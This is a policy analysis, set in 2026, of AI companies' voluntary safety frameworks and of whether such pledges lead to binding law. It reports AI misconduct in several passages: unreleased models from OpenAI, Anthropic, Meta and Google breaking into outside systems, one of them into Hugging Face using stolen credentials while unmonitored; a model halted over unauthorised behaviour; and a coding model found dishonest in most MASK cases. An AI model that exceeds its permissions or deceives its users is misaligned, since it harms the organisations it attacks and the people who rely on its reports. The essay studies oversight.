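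The last goal produced the most impressive result. Anthropic compared its automated attacker with the people who had entered its reward scheme, using eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifier. The automated attacker did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, but the goal was specific enough that failure would have been fairly obvious.

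The company postponed the security goal because it had moved staff to another security project that it considered more urgent. It announced the delay ten days before the deadline. When it later declared the work broadly done, it acknowledged that it had not concentrated on physical controls, which the original description included.

Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data against its constitution, a document describing how it wants Claude to behave. It did so, but stopped routine checks because they found nothing its other reviews had missed. It also deliberately trained misaligned models to test whether its methods could catch them, though less extensively than it had intended. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic says it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out.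 Stopping redundant checks is sensible and doesn't breach that aim, but retiring the goal with the other work unfinished comes close to doing so. Outsiders know about the shortfall only because Anthropic admitted it, which is to the roadmap's credit.

### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's most important threshold under version 3 concerns AI that speeds up AI development. A model or family of models crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress runs at double its normal pace and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The company has revised this definition twice since February. In July 2026 it decided that steady or slowing progress would not cross the threshold, even if AI tools were making progress far faster than it would have been without them. It said it wanted the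 threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement.

Four months later, the outside assessor METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR had spent 11 weeks examining the company's research with access to internal data, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and said it looked as though Anthropic had crossed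 it.

In a filing shortly before METR's review, Anthropic told investors only that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a document published on 9 November, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed the threshold.

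METR's review and the announcement were five days apart, so the review may have hastened the announcement. But Anthropic gave a different basis for its decision, and a company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons to tell investors what it knows. The review went beyond what the RSP clearly required, since Anthropic had not yet declared any model highly capable. However, Anthropic could remove non-public information from what METR published, and METR said the published version lacked some of the findings that mattered most to its conclusions about risk.

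At this threshold, Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of roadmap goals, such as keeping central records of all critical AI development, along with Risk Reports that outsiders review. The old policy would have required the company to argue that it had made the risks acceptable. The surviving promise to delay probably did not apply. It required a highly capable model, existing or imminent, and either clear evidence that no rival was close or strong evidence that every rival that was close was also careful. So when Amodei announced a delay in training later that month, he went further than the written policy clearly required. Anthropic was also considering a change to the RSP to keep humans in control of developing new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

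### Which parts of the RSP deepened

The table compares the policy just before version 3.0 with the one in force from July 2026, using the scale of depth.

| Part of the policy | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing when safeguards aren't ready | Specific promise, with an exception for careless rivals | Specific promise in two narrow situations | Shallower |
| Protecting weights from states | Promise to meet a standard that was never clearly defined | Recommendation to the industry | Shallower |
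| Showing that automated research is safe | Promise to make the case | Recommendation to the industry | Shallower |
| Preparing future safeguards | Broad standards | Dated goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding | More specific, less binding |
| Explaining the overall risk | Reports tied to particular thresholds | Regular public reports, covering some unreleased models | Deeper |
| Review by outsiders | Expert advice and a check on procedure | Public review of the reasoning, in some circumstances | Deeper |

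Later versions of Anthropic's framework mostly strengthened oversight further. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, but it also guaranteed the unredacted version to at least 200 employees instead of all ordinary staff.

Three parts of the policy became shallower and two became deeper. For now, Anthropic has accepted more scrutiny of its decisions but fewer restrictions on them. The changes are not equally important. The promise to pause could have lost Anthropic the most money, and it was why many people cared about the RSP. Outside reviewers can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but the present policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything in response. A government or a large customer could still act on the reports.

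### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" models

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and determine that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully. It also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This exception is tighter than Anthropic's from 2024 because OpenAI has to meet several conditions before using it, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

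The same revision reduced the framework to two levels. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while developing it as well. Severe harm here means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

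OpenAI first applied the "High" safeguards in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI acted as a precaution, as Anthropic had two months earlier, without firm evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It trained the system to refuse dangerous requests and added automated monitors that checked conversations about biology. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, became the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in its ability to aid cyberattacks, again as a precaution.

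The second designation led to an argument over what the framework required. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should also have had safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined strong cyber abilities with the ability to act on their own for long periods. That may have been its intention, but OpenAI settled the ambiguity after it had a model to release, and in the way that required less of it. Stelling and colleagues' complaint about vague wording in safety frameworks applies here, even though OpenAI had declared the threshold crossed.

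OpenAI reached its highest level about seven months later. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities, and on 1 September it confirmed the designation in *Path to Astra*. It limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The designation also led OpenAI to stop internal projects on Astra that did not meet stronger controls.

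OpenAI made a real sacrifice by restricting the most advanced abilities of Astra, its flagship product, and it did so under a framework it had written before the model existed. But the framework also allowed OpenAI to begin releasing Astra two days after calling it "Critical", because it required adequate safeguards and OpenAI judged that it had them. OpenAI may also have been cautious because its own agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Its pauses and its rewriting of the framework that summer make the threshold's effect even harder to isolate.

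### xAI's honesty test

xAI chose a threshold that anyone could understand. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it said it would deploy systems only if they were dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that the Center for AI Safety helped to create. MASK first establishes what a model answers to a question in neutral conditions, then puts it under pressure to give a different answer. A model that lied in 49 per cent of these cases would pass, so this was a lenient standard.

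That month xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which failed to meet the threshold. Its model card gives a dishonesty rate of about 72 per cent. xAI said the result was not a serious concern because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it as a general assistant.

This argument has some merit, because few programmers will ask a coding tool questions like those in MASK. But a coding model can also mislead its users, for instance by claiming a program has passed its tests when it hasn't. If xAI thought the standard was wrong for coding models, it could have said so in the framework before it had the result. Exempting a model afterwards means that even a precise threshold restrains the company only when the company agrees that it should.

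### When a threshold led to costly action

Anthropic and OpenAI both applied safeguards before they were sure that a model had crossed a threshold. A company that wanted only to minimise its obligations could have used the uncertainty to justify waiting. Karnofsky reasonably worried that companies would have an incentive to deny a crossing, but the two companies mostly resisted that incentive with Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex.

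In those cases, the companies had classifiers and monitors ready, so they could take precautions and keep selling the models. Anthropic says it was able to meet ASL-3 "at reasonable costs". It gave up its stricter promises when it concluded that no single company could put the next safeguards in place, and that keeping those promises might therefore have meant stopping development. Companies also accepted limits on CFCs more easily when they had a substitute to sell.

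But money doesn't explain every case. Protecting the weights against more insiders would not have ended Anthropic's business, and xAI could presumably have spent longer training its coding model to be honest. In both cases, as in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company settled what the rule required shortly before release, or after it had the result. An outside body with the power to approve such changes would have made them harder, and none of these companies had given anyone outside that power. (Anthropic consults its Trust on changes to the RSP, but the board decides.)

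The hardest test of a voluntary commitment would be a model that has clearly crossed a threshold while its safeguard is still missing, a competitor is close behind and there has been no recent scandal. Anthropic rewrote its commitment before facing that situation. OpenAI's handling of Astra came closest, but Astra followed a scandal, and OpenAI judged that the safeguards were ready.

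## Whether pledges bring binding law or delay it

A law could give an outsider the power to stop a company from loosening its safety framework just before a release. Many defenders of the frameworks expected them to lead to laws, but legislators may instead conclude from them that the companies are already handling the problem.

The argument that pledges delay binding law is strongest if chances to legislate are rare. A frightening new model puts AI in the news for a few months, and legislators look for something to do. The companies sign a pledge, everyone announces progress, and legislators move on to other subjects. If a company weakens its pledge a year later, few people are watching, and advocates of a law have to wait for the next scare. This can happen even if the companies mean what they promise and legislators sincerely want to see whether the pledge works.

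### How much restraint stops a law

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled this kind of pre-emption in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, an industry can restrain itself before anyone campaigns for a law. Consumers then decide whether to organise politically, which takes money and effort. The industry keeps them from organising by giving them part of what they would have fought for, much as a company can sometimes keep a competitor out of its market by making entry unprofitable.

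An example with invented numbers shows how much it must offer. Suppose each safety measure is worth 10 to the public, and a campaign would end in a law requiring eight measures.

| Cost of the campaign | Public's net gain from it if companies do nothing | Voluntary measures needed to prevent it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 70 | 7 |
| 40 | 40 | 4 |
| 70 | 10 | 1 |
| 90 | −10 | 0 |

If the campaign costs 40, companies can prevent it by adopting four measures. A law would then add only four more, worth 40 in total, so the campaign would bring no net gain. Companies must adopt more measures when the public can organise more easily.

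In this example, the public does as well with four voluntary measures as it would by winning the law and paying for the campaign, and the companies do better. Maxwell and colleagues identified conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off, once the costs of influencing policy are included. Preventing a law is therefore not always bad for the public. But the companies must keep taking the four measures after the campaign ends. If they can drop them a year later, the public loses the measures and has to pay another 40 to campaign again. An AI company can rewrite its safety framework, so campaigners have good reason to value its promises at less than face value.

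Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies released less toxic waste when the threat of regulation increased, using membership of conservation groups to measure that threat. This supports the idea that companies restrain themselves when they fear a law, but it is weaker evidence that their restraint prevented one.

Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) adds boycotts and the passage of time. In their model, allowing self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Without an active regulator, companies restrain themselves to avoid or end boycotts, which helps activists and hurts companies. With an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to head off public rules, which helps companies and hurts activists. On this view, voluntary commitments are most useful to the public when a law is not achievable, and most likely to do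 harm when one is close.

### What people want once companies have acted

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action reduces the demand for law. They ran experiments with voters, government officials and environmental activists reached with help from Audubon, a bird conservation group. Participants said how strongly they supported strict rules, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then read about voluntary measures and answered again. The measures were either demanding (containers with 70 per cent recycled content) or modest (30 per cent), and either half or all of the industry had agreed to them.

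Relatively modest measures made all three groups less interested in strict regulation, especially if every company had joined. The researchers then used simulations to estimate what this might do to political contests. Malhotra (2019) gives these results:

| What the industry does | Contests in which supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---:|
| Nothing | 68% |
| Every company adopts modest measures | 16% |
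| Every company adopts demanding measures | 4% |

An industry can therefore get about four fifths of the largest effect with a weak pledge that every company signs. This should worry anyone who values broad agreement among AI companies for its own sake. The White House Accord, a joint pledge that covers the best-known American developers and leaves most details to them, resembles the measures that had this large effect in the simulations.

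Three behavioural scientists reported a similar effect in 2019, after six experiments on easy and hard policies. The hard policy was usually a carbon tax, and the easy one was a "nudge" that would sign households up to renewable electricity unless they opted out. Some people considered the tax alone or before hearing about the nudge, while others could support the nudge first or at the same time.

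| People compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---:|---:|
| 201 members of the public | 70% | 55% |
| 401 members of the public | 72% | 63% |
| 399 who read that the tax would raise the cost of basic goods | 46% | 38% |
| About 400 who read the same warning in another experiment | 45% | 26% |
| 409 members of the public | 61% | 43% |
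| 321 graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| 379 members of the public | 70% | 60% |

The second, third and last differences could each be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clear. A nudge about pension savings left support for the carbon tax at 44 per cent, so people weren't simply reluctant to back two policies at once. More than half of the full sample of policy graduates had held jobs where they influenced policy, so such experience evidently doesn't prevent the effect.

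In the last experiment, telling people that the nudge would do little to reduce emissions reduced the harm it did to support for the tax. Of those told, 72 per cent supported the tax, and they remained just as willing to support the nudge. Companies and advocates may therefore do less to weaken support for law if they say openly that a pledge is inadequate. Amodei's warning against trusting self-regulation could help in this way.

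These findings may not carry over to AI, because a carbon tax raises people's own bills, which gives them a reason to hope that something easier will work, whereas the direct burden of an AI safety law falls on a few companies. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments are closer to AI in this respect. Other researchers have found that support for legislation can rise after companies announce a change, such as a switch to cage-free eggs, because the announcement draws attention to the problem, though the direction of the effect depended partly on people's politics. All these experiments measure stated public support, which is only one influence on what a legislature does.

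### Voluntary measures and federal law

When the Biden administration announced the 2023 pledges, it also promised to issue an executive order and pursue bipartisan legislation. The order, issued that October, required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government the results of their red-teaming and how they protected the models' weights. This turned parts of two voluntary promises into legal reporting duties, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

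In autumn 2026 Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, described several bipartisan proposals in Congress that would require independent audits, incident reports, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November. One older proposal, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that it hasn't passed.

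Some of the best evidence that pledges delay binding law comes from the federal government's own words. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly turned down sweeping federal legislation in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing". Christiano said in 2023 that he would have serious reservations about voluntary policies if they made regulation harder, and a president offering voluntary measures in place of a law is close to the case he was worried about.

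The reversal of spring 2026 may be another example of pledges pre-empting law. After Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June made early government access voluntary. Meanwhile, according to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let a federal testing centre evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. With all five companies cooperating, officials had less reason to compel them, but no public evidence shows that this decided the matter.

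But the Trump administration would probably have opposed a strict federal law even without any pledges. In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have overridden those laws without requiring companies to have safety frameworks or outside checks. The pledges gave the White House something to announce, but they did not cause its dislike of regulation. They also did not stop it from using binding powers. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

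Political spending is another possible explanation for the lack of a law. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. If Congress does not act, it is hard to tell whether legislators were satisfied with voluntary pledges or afraid of campaign spending against them.

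### What the new laws took from companies

California, New York and Illinois did not wait for Congress. CSIS compared six state bills with the Seoul pledge, the EU's code for general-purpose AI and a transparency law that Anthropic had proposed. All nine texts would have companies write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess the risks of their models and take steps to reduce them. Leading companies were already doing these things to varying degrees, and at Seoul they had promised to do them. Nearly all the texts also call for security measures such as protecting model weights, which the White House pledge had included in 2023. (Anthropic's proposal is the exception.)

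The laws differ mostly in what they add.

| | California's S.B. 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's S.B. 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Yearly audits begin in 2028 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Outside evaluation | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Compulsory | Compulsory, with exceptions |
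| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Mainly through a separate EU law |

California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the EU maximum would be $600 million, far more than either state can impose for a single violation.

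Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on every company whose models it covers. A company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies. The code requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the company can't find qualified people. It also includes something close to the promise to pause, since a signatory must not go ahead with a model unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the European AI Office's supervision.

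S.B. 53 turns several common practices into duties. A large developer must explain in its framework how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards and protects unreleased weights, all subjects that Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies already covered. The law also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and it bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Most of the state bills also require companies to keep their compliance records for five years after a model's life ends. Companies had not generally promised to do these additional things, so the legislation deepened their commitments as well as making them enforceable.

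However, CSIS doubts that the influence ran in one direction. It describes companies, officials, academics and campaigners working on several texts at once and borrowing from one another. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported a strict California bill in 2024 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. The computing threshold in the state laws came from Biden's executive order. The matching clauses are therefore good evidence that legislators used what companies had learned, as Karnofsky hoped, but they don't show that the companies' promises made legislators act.

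European rules also cover more of the market. The state laws apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's strictest duties begin at a tenth that many. By one set of public estimates, only three models had passed the state threshold by May 2026, and about 15 others had passed only the European one. The state count is probably too low, because it includes no Anthropic models, and Anthropic evidently expects S.B. 53 to apply to it, since it wrote a compliance document for the law.

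### Laws that enforce what companies write

S.B. 53 requires a company to follow its own published framework. The company can change the framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days.

As in Tarn's case, a fine for secretly dropping a safeguard does little to stop a company from openly revising its promise.

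Enforcement can also discourage companies from promising much. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its RSP, shortly before S.B. 53 took effect. The framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the state had no obvious way to enforce it because the promise was in the RSP. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight, and she presents this as Anthropic minimising its obligations. A cautious lawyer might have recommended the same thing to any company, since the law penalises companies for breaking ambitious promises but not for promising little.

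Vague wording makes such laws harder to apply. In February 2026 Google released an update to its Deep Think reasoning mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for the Gemini 3 Pro model. Google's framework requires new safety evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model applied, then said Google had run additional ones. Gallagher suspects people were using a new, unannounced model for a week before Google published its model card. If Google ran the additional tests, it may well have followed its framework, but outsiders couldn't check this before the release.

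Compulsory audits would help with such disputes, but an auditor who checks compliance with an undemanding framework will probably approve it. Illinois could run into this problem when its audits begin. Gallagher points to financial accounting as an alternative. A specialist board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting standards, so companies don't write the rules their auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which government-licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks S.B. 53's lack of detailed requirements may be an advantage because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good ones. That is a fair objection to putting technical standards in a statute, but it is less persuasive against requiring someone outside the company to approve a weaker framework before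 it takes effect.

### How companies responded when law was close

California's S.B. 1047 directly tested whether companies would accept binding versions of their promises. In Seoul in May 2024, they had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. The bill would have forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to have yearly outside audits and to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have put duties on the operators of computing clusters. A first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model.

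| Company | Position on S.B. 1047 in 2024 | Position on later rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed S.B. 53 and signed the EU code |
| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules, and signed the EU code |
| Google | Opposed it | Signed the EU code, but warned that it could slow AI in Europe |
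| Meta | Opposed it | Refused to sign the EU code |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported it | Signed only the code's safety and security chapter |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed S.B. 1047 within about three months of signing the Seoul pledge. This doesn't prove that their pledge was insincere, because the bill contained requirements they had never agreed to, and a company may reasonably object to a single state regulating a national industry. But it suggests that companies care at least as much about who judges compliance as about what the rule requires. Under the pledge, they would decide for themselves when a risk was intolerable, whereas under the bill the attorney general could have taken the question to court.

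S.B. 53 left that judgement largely with the companies, and it met less resistance. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise practices that leading developers already followed. This is real support for binding law from a company that had made voluntary promises, but it fails the refusal test because Anthropic was already doing what it agreed to be bound to do. Signing the EU code is also weak evidence that companies changed their minds, since the AI Act would bind them anyway.

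Musk's support for S.B. 1047 doesn't fit either side of the argument well. His company, xAI, had signed no commitments in 2023 and hadn't yet published a safety framework, but he backed a stricter law than most of the early signatories would accept. An earlier pledge was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a company's leader to support regulation.

### Promises that courts can already enforce

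The Federal Trade Commission provides the most direct route from a voluntary promise to a binding one. Facebook is the best example. In 2011 the agency accused it of deceiving users by breaking its own privacy promises. Facebook settled and accepted an order that required outside assessments of its privacy practices for 20 years. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for allegedly violating the order. The case meets the test of cause better than anything in the AI companies' record so far, because the broken promises were the basis of the complaint. It also passes the refusal test, because Facebook is very unlikely to have volunteered for 20 years of outside assessments.

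FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson began investigating several leading AI companies in 2026 for unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers. Baker Botts expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives. Ferguson is also vice chair of a White House task force that is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. He has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win regulations that keep out competitors, so he may be more willing to punish a false statement than to support a new safety rule.

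A company that revises its policy openly is safer from such a case, but not immune. In 2004 the FTC accused Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics, of loosening its privacy policy and applying the change to data that customers had handed over under the old promise. A promise about how a company will train its next model has no obvious equivalent to those customers, because the public hasn't given the company anything in return. Wildeford recounts that Google removed its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. The removal might have angered staff who had joined because of the promise, but a consumer would have struggled to show that Google had deceived them.

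A company can be liable for negligence even if it made no promise to the injured person. Wildeford draws on a paper by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, which describes three cases in which a lawsuit might succeed: a company carelessly lets its AI create a damaging computer worm, an AI system pursues a goal in a harmful way, or a company leaves out reasonable safeguards against criminals. In each case, common industry practice would be part of the evidence.

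But common practice doesn't settle what counts as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive the forecast. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI companies therefore can't reliably protect themselves from liability by agreeing on a weak standard. A company's own stricter policy is also usually admissible as evidence, although American courts generally don't treat breaking it as proof of negligence. If they did, companies would have a reason to keep their policies lax.

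Securities law now matters more because Anthropic sells shares to the public. A listed company can face a lawsuit or a government penalty if it misleads investors about something important. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle accusations that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. Courts are more forgiving of general aspirations. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Hewlett-Packard had misled shareholders by promoting a code of ethics that its chief executive then broke. The court reasoned that the code stated aspirations and didn't claim that everyone was complying.

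A specific promise, such as to add a safeguard by a certain date, is therefore riskier for Anthropic than saying that it cares about safety. Its legal department may try to make the next version of the RSP vaguer. Yet securities law can also give a voluntary threshold some force. In November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which it might not have disclosed if it were still a private company. Securities law didn't require Anthropic to act on the threshold, though, and it lets shareholders recover only their own losses, so people harmed by a dangerous model would need some other law.

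### Whether the pledges raised or lowered the legal standard

State laws ended up close to what leading companies were already doing. The new laws left out S.B. 1047's shutdown requirement. California's legislators added compulsory outside evaluation to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone who thinks pledges lower the legal standard could argue that company practice became the most that legislators would require.

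Yet the frameworks of 2023 and 2024 didn't stop California's legislators from passing S.B. 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He didn't argue that companies were already regulating themselves. A year later he signed S.B. 53, which has much the same limitation, so that objection probably wasn't his whole reason for the veto. Industry opposition is a more plausible cause of the retreat than satisfaction with the industry's pledges.

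The pledges probably made the modest laws easier to pass. Legislators could point to a dozen existing frameworks when companies called the idea unworkable, and they could require companies to follow their own policies without settling the technical questions. S.B. 53 would probably not exist in its present form if no company had written a safety framework. California might have passed a different law instead, or it might have passed nothing after the veto of S.B. 1047.

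Illinois has gone beyond the other two states by requiring outside evaluation, which most companies had not volunteered for. Its legislators had approved S.B. 315 by June 2026, before the break-ins that came to light that summer and before the White House Accord, so neither can explain the requirement. They may have been reacting to Mythos, or found audits easier to defend once Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews.

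Europe offers a rough comparison because the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before any of the pledges. The EU's rules cover more models and carry much larger fines than the American ones. This is consistent with pledges weakening law, but the EU also regulates many other industries more strictly than the United States does. The companies' frameworks helped the drafters of the EU's code too, which was still stricter than the state laws.

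Pledges have most plausibly delayed binding law in Washington, where officials have openly preferred self-regulation to legislation. Even there, the administration didn't want a strict law, and the pledges seem to have been more a convenient alternative than the reason for its reluctance. The states have required companies to write and publish their safety policies, but not to keep the most demanding promise of 2023 and 2024, which was to withhold a model they couldn't make safe. The EU code comes closest to requiring this, but the company still proposes what counts as safe enough.

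## Whether pledges or incidents produced the new commitments of 2026

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by late November 2026, but AI companies took on several new obligations that year. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work. Six companies signed the White House Accord and later accepted dates for carrying it out. Most of them had been making safety promises for three years, so each promise may have led to a deeper one. Other explanations are also possible, since their models had broken into other organisations' computers, researchers had resigned in protest, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

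| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 June | Anthropic calls for frontier labs to slow down together |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its AI broke into the company Hugging Face |
| 30 July and 5 August | Anthropic and then Meta report break-ins by their own models |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and a rewrite of its safety framework |
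| 12 September | Amodei promises embedded evaluators, and OpenAI soon does the same |
| 18 September | Google reports break-ins by Gemini in May |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the Accord |
| 26 October | Anthropic's share prospectus mentions a training delay |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces its new measures, and OpenAI proposes shared limits |
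| 3 December | The Accord's signatories accept dates |

### What slowed OpenAI

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

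OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI said that Astra might meet this threshold. Astra had played no part in the breach, but OpenAI still slowed its development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may be the first time a frontier lab has committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

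OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the breach and Astra's possible rating as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards. An incident and an earlier promise therefore both appear to have contributed to what OpenAI did that August, and the details help show how much each mattered.

The July breach explains OpenAI's new monitoring better than the company's earlier pledge does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, which could account for its monitoring of all of Astra's work with tools from 7 August. But OpenAI also made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated only "High". The rule about Critical models didn't require that, and a lack of monitoring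 was what had gone wrong in July.

The breach also explains the two-week training pause better than the framework does. OpenAI says it used the time to isolate its training systems, strengthen network controls and expand monitoring. It held back some larger training runs for longer.

Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing required, because it checks every piece of text a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. The pause had delayed Astra's release by some weeks as of 1 September, according to Fortune (2026).

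OpenAI also decided to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. An embarrassed company may write stricter rules or use the rewrite to drop rules it finds awkward. The decision to rewrite is not evidence of a deeper commitment until people can compare the old and new texts.

OpenAI paused training again in September. KTVU reports that on 28 September the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and that it said it had to weigh the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. Commercial reasons are enough to explain this decision without an earlier promise, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product, especially two months after a sister model broke into another company. Earlier commitments may still have helped indirectly, if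 they were why OpenAI employed people to run safety tests and listened to them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised on 12 September would have desks in Anthropic's offices, entry badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*, a Romanian report based on the Associated Press. Anthropic's safety framework already provided for outside review of some risk reports. The promise was a deeper obligation because people who work in the building can notice things that a company leaves out of a report. However, Mowshowitz pointed out that Anthropic has not yet given the evaluators all the access it promised.

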